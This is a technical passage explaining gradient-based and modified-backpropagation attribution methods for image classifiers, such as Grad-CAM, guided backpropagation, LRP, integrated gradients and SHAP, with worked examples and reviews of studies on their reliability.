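Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a convolutional layer, usually the last one. Each filter in such a layer produces a grid of activations, called a feature map. Units in the late layers tend to respond to things like parts of objects, and their place in the grid still shows roughly where in the image the part is. Let Aᵏ be the k-th feature map, Z the number of positions in it and S the class score before softmax. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map a weight, which is the average of the derivatives over all positions:

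αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and keeps only the positive values:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ·Aᵏ)

The resulting map is bright where the filters that raise the class score are active. Selvaraju and colleagues use the ReLU because positions with negative values probably belong to other classes, and they found localization was worse without it.

They repeated the ImageNet localization test with the VGG-16 network and drew boxes from both kinds of map:

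| Method, on VGG-16 | Error, top class | Error, top five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 61.12% | 51.46% |
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 46.41% |

The 46.41% happens to match the 46.4% from 2013, but that figure came from a different network and a different set of images.

Grad-CAM's main limitation is its low resolution. The map has the same resolution as the layer it comes from, which for VGG-16 is a 14 × 14 grid, and earlier layers with finer grids separate the classes less well. Selvaraju and colleagues note that such a map can locate the cat but can't show why the network predicted "tiger cat". To show the stripes and pointed ears, they multiply the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map.

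Averaging the derivatives can also put importance in the wrong place. Suppose a feature map has four positions and an activation of 4 at two of them. The score's derivative is 2 at the first of these and 0 at the other three positions. The weight is 2/4 = 0.5, so both active positions get a value of 2, although a small change at the second would not affect the score.

### Changing the gradient without changing the classifier

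Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raised an objection to all the methods above that use the class score. Adding the same function g(x) to every class score multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by e to the power of g(x), which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for every input. But each score's gradient changes by the gradient of g, and g can be any differentiable function.

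For example, suppose the small network's f is the score of class A, and class B always scores 0. At (2, 1), the scores are 1 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Adding 10·x1 to both scores takes only two more hidden units, ReLU(x1) and ReLU(−x1), with output weights of 10 and −10. The scores become 21 and 20, but the probabilities stay the same. The gradient of A's score changes from (−1, 5) to (9, 5), so x1 changes from the less important feature, counting against A, to the more important one, counting in its favour.

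*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, a large ImageNet classifier. It describes a change to the network that badly distorts the heatmaps computed from the scores but leaves the probabilities and the heatmaps computed from them unchanged. Someone would have to make such a change deliberately, but the usual training loss doesn't directly discourage a shared term from appearing by itself, because the loss depends on the scores only through the probabilities.

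To avoid the effect of a term shared by all the class scores, we can differentiate the difference between two class scores or the logarithm of a class's probability. The gradient of the log probability is the gradient of that class's score minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the class scores.

| Quantity | Gradient in the original network | Gradient after adding 10·x1 |
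|---|---|---|
| Score of A | (−1, 5) | (9, 5) |
| Score of A minus score of B | (−1, 5) | (−1, 5) |
| Log-probability of A | (−0.27, 1.34) | (−0.27, 1.34) |

For the same reason, the softmax argument doesn't apply to the probability gradient that Baehrens and colleagues used. With more than two classes, a score difference requires choosing a rival class, and the answer can depend on the choice. The features that distinguish a gazelle from an impala may not be the ones that distinguish it from a truck. The log-probability covers all the rivals at once, but Srinivas and Fleuret note that its gradient is close to zero when the network is confident, so small irregularities left over from training can dominate it. They also show that adding a tiny, rapidly oscillating sine wave to the loss (the negative log-probability of the correct class) barely changes its value but can greatly change its gradient.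 Using log-probabilities therefore answers the softmax argument, but the gradient can still be unreliable.

Although score gradients can be anything, the gradients of ordinary networks often highlight the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this happens because a class score also roughly measures how typical an image is of its class, so the gradient shows how to make the image more typical. To test this, they trained several versions of a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had an extra training term that made its scores a better model of the images in each class, and another had a term that made them a worse model. They then erased the pixels with the smallest gradients and measured how much accuracy remained. The gradients of the first version were better at identifying unimportant pixels than those of the ordinary network, and the gradients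 of the second were worse.

More surprisingly, the first version's gradients were better at finding the pixels that the ordinary network didn't need than the ordinary network's own gradients were. A convincing map may therefore reflect what the class looks like more than how the particular network makes its decision. Srinivas and Fleuret advise avoiding score gradients for interpretation where possible.

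### Do large gradients mark the informative pixels?

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches gradient saliency, and describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at". Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether large gradients mark the informative pixels. They trained an image classifier and ranked the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients. They then made two new datasets, one with only the top k% of each image's pixels and one with only the bottom k%, and set all other pixels to zero. They trained a new network on each dataset and subtracted the bottom-k% network's test accuracy from the top-k% network's. If large gradients mark the informative pixels, the difference should be positive. Random rankings would give a difference of about zero.

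| Images | Network | Difference for ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Two hidden layers | Positive for every k below 100% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | Two hidden layers | About the same as random for most k |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ResNet50 | Negative for k below 40% |
| ImageNet-10 (photographs) | ResNet18 | Negative for k below 40% |

On the two sets of photographs, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest. With three other architectures and k at 20%, the differences were about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points. Networks given adversarial training, which teaches them to withstand small harmful changes to their input, did much better, with positive differences on all four datasets and differences of about 15 points for the three other architectures.

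As Shah and colleagues acknowledge, this test measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may not be what the original network used. The shape of the erased area might also reveal the class. They therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew which part of each image determined the class. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is at the top in half the images. Ordinary networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and erasing the square pattern almost never changed their predictions, so they clearly relied on the digit. Yet their gradients highlighted both blocks.

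In what Shah and colleagues call feature leakage, the gradient for one image highlights places where the informative feature appears in other images. When they put the digit at the top in every image, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted only the digit. They also proved that leakage can occur in an idealized network with one very wide hidden layer. Their theorem uses simplified data in which the signal can appear in any of several blocks. It describes an optimal classifier whose gradient is equally large in all of those blocks, whichever one contains the signal.

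A function of two inputs shows why. Suppose f = x1 + x2, and in every example one input carries the signal and the other is 0. At (1, 0) the whole output comes from x1, but the gradient is (1, 1), because a signal in x2 would have raised the score just as much. The gradient correctly describes what would change the score. Shah and colleagues agree that the leakage seems natural in hindsight, but a person who sees the square pattern highlighted will probably conclude that the network used it. Gradient × input would correctly give (1, 0) here, but only because the unused input is 0. In BlockMNIST the uninformative block isn't blank, and SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and two other methods all leaked too.

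*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) also reports substantial leakage on BlockMNIST in an accurate, ordinarily trained model, this time using integrated gradients. Correcting the model with a single cleaned-up example greatly reduced the leakage without lowering accuracy.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) offers a reason why adversarial training produces cleaner maps. If an attacker can change each input by at most ε, the worst attack shifts every input by ε in its more harmful direction, and the damage is approximately ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. In the small network with ε = 0.1, moving from (2, 1) to (2.1, 0.9) lowers f by 0.1·(1 + 5) = 0.6. Training against such attacks therefore penalizes the same sum for the gradient of the loss, which tends to push many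 of its entries close to zero. This explains why the maps have fewer bright pixels, but it doesn't show that those pixels are the right ones. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on ordinary images in experiments by Shah and colleagues. Because it produces a different network, it can't explain the decisions of one already in use.

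## What do guided backpropagation and other altered backward passes compute?

Guided backpropagation and several related methods leave the network unchanged but alter the backward pass, blocking or reweighting parts of the signal as it passes from the output to the input. Their maps are usually much sharper than gradient maps, but many of them hardly depend on the class they are supposed to explain.

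### Three ways back through a ReLU

The gradient, Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet and guided backpropagation all pass a signal backward through a weighted sum in the same way, multiplying it by the weights and adding up the results. They differ at the ReLU. The gradient blocks the signal if the unit was inactive in the forward pass. The deconvnet blocks the signal if it is negative, whether or not the unit was active. Guided backpropagation blocks it in either case.

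In the small network, the signals that reach h1, h2 and h3 from the output are the output weights 2, −3 and 1. At (2, 1), h3 is inactive.

| Rule | Signal after h1, h2, h3 | Map for (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2, −3, 0 | (−1, 5) |
| Deconvnet | 2, 0, 1 | (1, 3) |
| Guided backpropagation | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 2) |

The guided map gives both inputs the same positive score, although raising x1 lowers f. It differs from the gradient because of h2, which contributes −3 to the gradient for x1 and +3 for x2. Guided backpropagation blocks the backward signal of −3 at h2, which removes both contributions and leaves only the 2 that each input gets through h1. The map (2, 2) is the gradient of a smaller network without h2 and h3.

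Springenberg and colleagues blocked negative signals because those signals belong to units that reduce the activation they wanted to visualize. Joshi and Guerzhoy (2023) argue for this in *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*. A pixel can raise an output by activating features that support it, or by suppressing a feature whose absence supports it. Any image lacks far more features than it contains, so Joshi and Guerzhoy think evidence from absent features makes less sense in a saliency map.

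That is a reasonable argument for dropping the +3 that x2 gets for suppressing h2. But the same step also drops the −3 for x1, which is evidence against the class from a feature that is present. If the output weight of h2 changes from −3 to −30, the gradient becomes (−28, 32), but the guided map stays (2, 2).

Joshi and Guerzhoy describe the highlighted pixels as those with a path to the output on which every unit is active and every partial derivative is positive. A positive score requires at least one such path, but other paths also affect its size. A unit in a deep network adds up the signals from the layer above before the rule checks the sign of the total. If it receives 5 from one unit and −3 from another, the total of 2 goes through.

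### Why a network without pooling needed a new rule

Many image classifiers contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small window of a feature map. If a window contains 3, 7, 1 and 4, the layer outputs 7 but not its position. The deconvnet therefore records the position of every maximum during the forward pass. Its backward pass uses these records, called switches, to send the signal back to those positions, and it puts zeros everywhere else in each window.

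The deconvnet gets information about the image only from the activation it starts with and the switches. The small network has no pooling, so its deconvnet map is (1, 3) for every input. A map like that may reflect something about the network, but it can't explain a particular prediction.

Springenberg and colleagues ran into this problem because they were trying to show that classifiers don't need max-pooling. They replaced each pooling layer with a convolution that moves two positions at a time, and the CIFAR-10 error of their best basic design fell from 9.74% to 9.08%. Without switches, the deconvnet could still visualize units in the first three layers, which respond to a limited range of patterns, but it produced no sharp, recognizable structure for higher layers. Guided backpropagation instead gets its information about the image from the pattern of active ReLUs, which differs from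 image to image.

Their evidence for the new rule was a visual comparison on a few images. To supply the deconvnet with switches, they replaced the larger steps in the trained network with 2×2 max-pooling. Guided backpropagation gave equally good pictures with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. Adding pooling after training might have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, so they also compared the methods on CaffeNet, which was trained with max-pooling, and the guided pictures were again cleaner. They didn't test whether changing the highlighted pixels would change the unit's activation. They noted that neither method computes a true gradient, only "an imputed version".

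Researchers nevertheless came to treat sharpness as an advantage. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) described guided backpropagation as the sharpest of the methods they compared. They also applied it to four ImageNet classifiers, using photographs of a wombat and a space shuttle, and found that the more accurate networks gave more sharply focused maps. Two photographs are weak evidence, and the comparison assumes that sharpness reflects how well a network picks out the features it needs.

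### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Grün and colleagues put layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), introduced by Bach and colleagues in 2015, in the same family because it also works backwards through the network one layer at a time. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) explains that LRP divides up the score itself. The output starts with a relevance equal to its score. LRP then divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, keeping the total constant, so the pixel relevances should add up to the score.

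The simplest rule divides a unit's relevance among the lower units in proportion to their contributions, where each contribution is the lower unit's value times its weight. In the small network, h1 contributes 4 to the output of 1 and h2 contributes −3, so these are their relevances. Applying the same rule down to the inputs gives them scores of (−2, 5), the same as gradient × input, and the remaining −2 goes to the bias of h1. Ancona and colleagues showed that the two methods are equivalent more generally, and they match exactly in networks built from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling.

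A more popular version, the αβ rule, treats positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( α·(xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ(xₖwₖⱼ)⁺ − β·(xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻ / Σₖ(xₖwₖⱼ)⁻ )·Rⱼ

Here xᵢ is the value of lower unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit i to upper unit j, and Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j. The superscripts mark the positive and negative contributions. Requiring α − β = 1 keeps the total relevance constant.

With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule passes relevance back only through positive contributions. In the small network, h1 is the only unit that contributes positively to the output, so it gets all the relevance, which is 1. It received 2 from x1 and 1 from x2, so the final scores are (2/3, 1/3).

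Samek and colleagues also describe the setting α = 2 and β = 1, which gives sharp heatmaps and can show contrary evidence as negative relevance. In the following table, the bias of h1 counts as one more input.

| Version of LRP | h1 | h2 | x1 | x2 | Bias of h1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 4 | −3 | −2 | 5 | −2 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 2/3 | 7/3 | −2 |

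The input scores and the bias add up to 1 in every row, but the positive-only version ranks x1 first and the other two rank x2 first. Setting x1 to zero leaves f at 1, while setting x2 to zero lowers it to −4, which doesn't support the positive-only ranking. Scores can therefore add up to the correct total without being divided sensibly among the inputs, and Samek and colleagues acknowledge that no single LRP rule works equally well for all models and datasets.

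They make a good case for dividing the score. In a street photograph that the network classifies as "scooter", the gradient map marks parts of the empty street, because something shaped like a motorbike there would raise the score. Their LRP map marks only the scooter. They also added up the relevance inside and outside hand-drawn boxes around objects in 20 categories. For airplanes and sheep, most of the relevance was on the object, but for chairs and sofas, much more of it was on the surroundings. These totals describe the network's use of context only if relevance depends on the network's decision, and later work showed that under several popular rules it mostly doesn't.

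### Why guided maps look like the image

A map that explains one class should change when someone asks about another. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) credits Mahendran and Vedaldi, among others, with observing in 2016 that gradient maps change a great deal when the class changes, while guided backpropagation and deconvnet maps stay almost the same. Nie and colleagues confirmed this and, in trying to explain it, concluded that guided backpropagation mostly recovers the input image.

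Their proof concerns a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer, with every weight drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. Such a network has learned nothing, so there is no decision worth explaining. For a small patch y of the image, the guided map is

Σᵢ max(0, vᵢ)·wᵢ, over the filters with wᵢ·y > 0

where wᵢ is the i-th filter and vᵢ is the weight from its unit at that position to the chosen class. Only filters that point to the same side as the patch are active. When they are added together, the parts at right angles to the patch tend to cancel, and what remains points in the patch's own direction.

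Suppose eight filters of length 1 point in evenly spaced directions, each with an output weight of 1, and the patch is (1, 0). Three filters are active: (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Their sum is (2.41, 0), a brighter copy of the patch.

The class enters the formula only through max(0, vᵢ). A different class selects and weights the active filters differently, but with enough active filters, their weighted average has nearly the same direction for every class, so the maps are roughly the same. Nie and colleagues proved that the other two rules, the gradient and the deconvnet, produce random noise in this network. The gradient keeps negative values of vᵢ, so the active filters cancel one another. The deconvnet includes filters on both sides of the patch, which also cancel.

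Max-pooling makes the deconvnet behave more like guided backpropagation. The largest value in a window most likely belongs to an active unit, so using the switches has much the same effect as checking which units were active. The match is imperfect, which may explain the odd textures in deconvnet pictures.

Small filters are essential to the recovery. For filters that cover 3×3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimated that about a thousand filters at most would bring the error below 0.1. A fully connected unit sees the whole image, so its filter has far more entries to average out. They tested this on a photograph of a tabby cat:

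- In a random convolutional network with 256 filters, guided backpropagation showed the cat, and the other two rules produced noise.
- In a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three rules produced noise.
- When they shrank the photograph to 64×64 pixels, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units still gave a worse picture than a convolutional one with 64 filters.
- With max-pooling added to the random convolutional network, the deconvnet showed the cat too.

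For trained networks, Nie and colleagues offer an argument but no proof. Trained filters no longer point in all directions, so some patches activate hardly any of them. First-layer filters, for example, tend to detect edges and filter out patches without them. The map then recovers only part of the image, with much of the background missing. They argue that this filtering doesn't depend on the class, because any two units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 should produce almost the same map. Their direct evidence is that the weights into two randomly chosen units had very similar histograms. This evidence is rather weak, because two units can have the same histogram and still have their large weights on completely different inputs.

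The experiments on the trained VGG-16 are more convincing. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues computed maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between them. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or the deconvnet. They also changed a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a type of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the other two barely did. When they gave the fully connected layers random weights and kept the trained convolutional layers, the guided map looked about the same. Randomizing a single early convolutional layer had more effect than randomizing a late one.

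These results show that guided maps contain information about the network, mainly about which patches get through its convolutional layers. They don't show that gradient maps are right. The gradient also gave very different maps for different classes in a VGG-16 with random weights, where the classes meant nothing, so changing with the class isn't enough to make a map a good explanation, though it is necessary.

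The recovery result affects how people should read guided maps. Joshi and Guerzhoy used them to study a network that detects which way up a photograph is. For one photograph that the network got wrong, the map showed the outline of a wine glass, and they suggested that the network had mistaken the glass for a light fixture, which is a reliable cue indoors. They called such interpretations speculative. The outline could appear whether or not the network relied on the glass, because the glass's edges would get through the early layers either way.

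### How positive-only rules lose track of the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) describe a different problem with LRP in *When Explanations Lie*. Passing relevance down one layer multiplies it by a matrix, so passing it down several layers multiplies it by a product of matrices. With α = 1 and β = 0, each matrix entry is a share of positive contributions, so no entry can be negative. Under fairly mild conditions, a long product of such matrices turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector.

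Take a network with two outputs, A and B, and two units in every layer. Each unit passes 2/3 of its relevance to one lower unit and 1/3 to the other, so apart from a factor of 1/3, each layer multiplies the relevance by

M = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

For two layers the product is M² = [[5, 4], [4, 5]], and for three it is M³ = [[14, 13], [13, 14]]. Dividing each column by its total gives the maps for A and B.

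| Layers | Map for A | Map for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) |
| 2 | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.44, 0.56) |
| 3 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |

Each extra layer averages the relevance again, which cuts the difference between the maps to a third, so after ten layers they would look identical.

Once the maps have collapsed in this way, the last layer can change only their overall size and sign, even though it determines which class the network predicts. The small network is too shallow for its maps to collapse, but it shows the effect on the sign. When the output weight of h2 changes to −30 and f falls to −26, the positive-only map goes from (2/3, 1/3) to (−17.3, −8.7), which is the original map multiplied by −26. After the map is rescaled for display, the picture would be the same with its colours inverted.

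The theorem covers infinite products of non-negative matrices that converge to a limit, excluding limits with a zero column or two orthogonal columns. Real networks have finitely many layers, so the collapse is only approximate. Sixt and colleagues found that it happens fastest in fully connected layers. It is slower in convolutional layers with overlapping filters, and 1×1 convolutions, which don't mix positions, cause it only within each position.

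To measure the collapse, they replaced the relevance at an upper layer with random numbers, sent it down to the input, and repeated this with different random numbers. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two results, which is 1 if the results point in the same direction. They used 200 images and three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. In most of the altered backward passes they tested, the similarity reached at least 0.99. For positive-only LRP, the median similarity was within a millionth of 1 even in the six-layer network.

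They also compared the map for each image's correct class with the map for a random class, using a measure of image similarity that is 1 for identical pictures. The methods that collapsed scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In a photograph of a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, positive-only LRP gave nearly the same map for both animals. The maps from the methods that collapsed also tended to stay the same when the researchers replaced trained weights with random ones, a test Adebayo and colleagues had proposed in 2018.

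Two of the methods, proportional LRP and DeepLIFT, didn't collapse. Proportional LRP is equivalent to gradient × input in networks like VGG-16, so it has negative entries. DeepLIFT sends back differences between the network's activity on the input and on a reference input. It keeps positive and negative relevance separate but lets each affect the other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT collapsed too.

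Negative entries help keep the maps distinct but don't guarantee it. If one entry of M becomes negative, giving [[2, 1], [−1, 2]], the cube is [[2, 11], [−11, 2]], and the maps for A and B stay at right angles. If both off-diagonal entries are negative, the cube is [[14, −13], [−13, 14]], and the two maps are nearly opposite. This fits what Sixt and colleagues found for the αβ rule. With the usual α = 2 and β = 1, it still collapsed. With α = 5 and β = 4, it collapsed less on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50. Settings large enough to prevent the collapse gave rather noisy maps.

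Some researchers had noticed the weak dependence on class and proposed repairs. One repair uses proportional LRP in the fully connected layers and the αβ rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, its maps changed with the upper layers, but only in the brightness of whole areas, while the fine details stayed the same. On ResNet-50, the global collapse remained. Another repair subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class. Sixt and colleagues argue that this increases the visible differences without solving the underlying problem.

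Their theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, because blocking negative signals means the backward pass is no longer multiplication by a fixed matrix. They agree with Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation fails in a different way. The theorem also doesn't cover PatternAttribution, another altered backward pass, for which they had only measurements and a partial argument.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem earlier partly because nobody knows what the correct map is, so it is easy to blame the network for a strange one. Most images in the standard datasets also contain only one class of object, so people rarely compare maps for two classes in the same picture. Sixt and colleagues concede that the collapse may not matter for some uses. A map of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan, for example, might need only local, low-level features, because these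 predict the disease and the scans contain little conflicting evidence.

### The alignment account

Nie and colleagues explain guided backpropagation, and Sixt and colleagues explain positive-only LRP, but the two methods produce similar maps. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, propose one explanation for both. They measure a map's resemblance to the input by cosine similarity, which they call alignment, and argue that these rules all work by removing negative terms that would reduce alignment.

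The reason this works is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer and no biases. There, the dot product of the gradient map and the input equals the sum of each active unit's backward signal times its activation. Active units have positive activations, so every negative signal lowers this sum. Blocking the negative signals raises it and tends to align the map more closely with the input.

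The small network behaves this way even with its bias. The alignment with the input (2, 1) is 0.26 for the gradient, 0.71 for the deconvnet and 0.95 for guided backpropagation. For positive-only LRP it is exactly 1, because the map (2/3, 1/3) is the input divided by 3. The match is exact partly by coincidence, since h1 weights both inputs equally. Still, the map seems to rank the inputs by importance when its values only reflect their sizes.

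Zheng and colleagues prove that the recovery theorem holds for any rule of this kind and for any random weights that favour no direction, whether or not they are Gaussian. They also extend the argument to deeper networks, proving that if the signal that arrives at a hidden layer already resembles that layer's activations, the map it produces below will resemble the input at least as well as the map from a random signal would. This second proof assumes that the units' weight vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other.

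They checked these claims on VGG-16 with ImageNet photographs. Alignment rose as they applied an altered rule to more layers, starting from the top. Alignment was much higher with random weights than with trained ones, and the assumptions also fitted random weights much better. In the trained network, the weight vectors were more similar to each other and varied more in length. The theory is therefore most accurate for untrained networks, which is also the main limitation of the earlier recovery proof.

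Zheng and colleagues ran two further experiments meant to show that the alignment account predicts behaviour better than its rivals. In the first, they drew weights from a non-Gaussian distribution that favoured no direction, and alignment was about as good as with Gaussian weights. It was significantly worse with weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. This supports their more general theorem, but it hardly counts against Nie and colleagues, who used Gaussian weights to make a proof possible and didn't claim that other distributions would fail.

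In the second experiment, Zheng and colleagues set most of the weights in the upper layers to zero instead of randomizing them. A fully connected layer kept the connections from only 0.25% of its inputs. The maps lost much of their content, whereas random weights had left them nearly unchanged. After a collapse, no change to the upper layers should matter, so they take this result as evidence against one. But matrices with so many zeros are closer to the cases that the collapse theorem excludes. Both mechanisms could operate in positive-only LRP.

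Researchers disagree about what guided maps are good for. Nie and colleagues describe them as in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. Zheng and colleagues see them as showing which input information the network uses, but not how much each part matters. In their example, a trained network's guided map of a bird keeps the bird's edges but loses the leaves and branches, because the background doesn't activate units in the higher layers.

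To test this reading, they fed guided maps back into a CIFAR-10 classifier as input images and measured how much the evidence for the original decision changed. The images fell into two groups. In the first, the map alone produced nearly the same evidence, while in the second the evidence changed greatly. The network classified images in the first group correctly more often.

So the maps do carry information that the network can use. But a map that is nearly the same for "cat" and "dog" can't show which pixels decided between the two classes. The maps seem better described as showing information that survives the early layers than information used in the decision.

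Guided backpropagation is still used, although Sarpong and Commey give it as their example of an altered rule that fails sanity checks. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, include it among the baselines for their own saliency methods. On VGG-16, after they chose which layer to read the map from, it scored 0.63 for placing its relevance on the object, compared with 0.55 for integrated gradients and 0.43 for random maps. Partial image recovery would produce such a high score, because if the network filters out the background, the bright pixels will mostly lie on the object, whichever class the map is supposed to explain.

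## Can the score be divided among the features?

The methods in the last two sections work backwards from the output through the network's weights. A more direct approach, known as occlusion, is to change part of the input, run the network forward again and see how the score changes. Zeiler and Fergus did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. The probability of the correct class dropped sharply when the square covered the object.

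For a single feature, the removal score is

score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ at its baseline value)

For the small network at (2, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), f stays at 1 without x1 and falls to −4 without x2, so the removal scores are 0 for x1 and 5 for x2. These add up to 5, but f is only 1 higher at (2, 1) than at the baseline, so the removal scores don't divide the network's score between the features.

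The zero for x1 also leaves out how f changes between x1 = 0 and x1 = 2. With x2 fixed at 1, f rises from 1 to 2 as x1 goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 1 as x1 goes from 1 to 2. Ancona and colleagues point out that the removal score with a baseline of zero equals the feature's value times the average derivative as that feature alone moves from zero to its value. For x1, the derivative is 1 over the first half and −1 over the second, so the average is 0.

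A single pixel rarely changes an image classifier's output much, so people usually cover a patch, and the patch's size affects the result. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found 35 a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, the maps focused on the main subject only when the patches were large. Each patch position requires its own forward pass, and Ancona and colleagues note that some removal methods take hours for one image.

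### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, changes all the features together. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each feature's average by the distance that feature moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the small network, the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) passes through the points (2α, α), where α is the fraction of the line covered. Unit h2 is active along the whole line, h3 is never active, and h1 switches on a third of the way along, where the inputs add up to 1.

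| Part of the line | Active units | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| First third | h2 | (−3, 3) |
| Other two thirds | h1 and h2 | (−1, 5) |

The average gradient is (−5/3, 13/3). Since x1 moved by 2 and x2 by 1, the scores are (−10/3, 13/3), which add up to 1.

In each small step along the line from the baseline x′ to the input x, f changes by the sum, over the features, of the derivative with respect to each feature times that feature's change. Integrated gradients totals these contributions separately for each feature, so the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′). This property is called completeness. It requires the derivatives to exist along nearly all of the line. For max(x1, x2), for example, neither derivative exists anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

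A computer approximates the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise checking the total each time. In the small network, 20 points give (−3.2, 4.4), which sums to 1.2, and 100 points give a total of 1.02.

They justified the method by its properties rather than by experiments, because every experiment they could think of left it unclear whether a strange result came from the method, the network or the altered test images. They call these properties axioms:

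- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score.
- Dummy: a feature that the function doesn't depend on gets a score of zero.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores.
- Completeness, as above.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
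- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline, they get equal scores.

The plain gradient fails the sensitivity axiom because it gives x a score of 0 in the earlier example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. Integrated gradients gives x a score of 1, because the derivative is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, and the average of 1/2 is multiplied by 2.

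*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) also lists invariance to shifting and stretching the inputs, provided that the network and the baseline change to match. Subtracting 1 from both inputs of the small network changes the gradient × input scores, but the integrated gradients stay at (−10/3, 13/3) if the baseline also moves to (−1, −1).

The axioms leave some choice of method, because other routes from the baseline to the input also give complete scores. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single route that satisfies symmetry for every function, but they acknowledge that averaging the scores from several routes can also satisfy all the axioms.

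### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value averages over routes that change one feature at a time. The small network has two such routes from (0, 0) to (2, 1), one through (2, 0) and the other through (0, 1):

| Order | Change due to x1 | Change due to x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 first | −4 | 5 |
| x2 first | 0 | 1 |
| Average | −2 | 3 |

The Shapley values are (−2, 3), which again add up to 1. For M features, the formula is

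φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features without feature i. The value v(S) is the output when the features in S are present and the others are absent. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even for simple functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives x1 all the credit, (1, 0), because x1 is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline to (1, 3). Shapley values give (1/2, 1/2), because the output rises from 0 to 1 only when the second input is changed, and each input comes second in one of the two possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues regard a preference for either answer as somewhat subjective. That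 seems fair, since x1 limits the output, but raising x1 alone would leave the output at 0.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which usually replaces the single baseline with an average over the data. It defines v(S) as the model's expected output given the values of the features in S. The scores then add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. For a linear model with independent features, feature i's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average.

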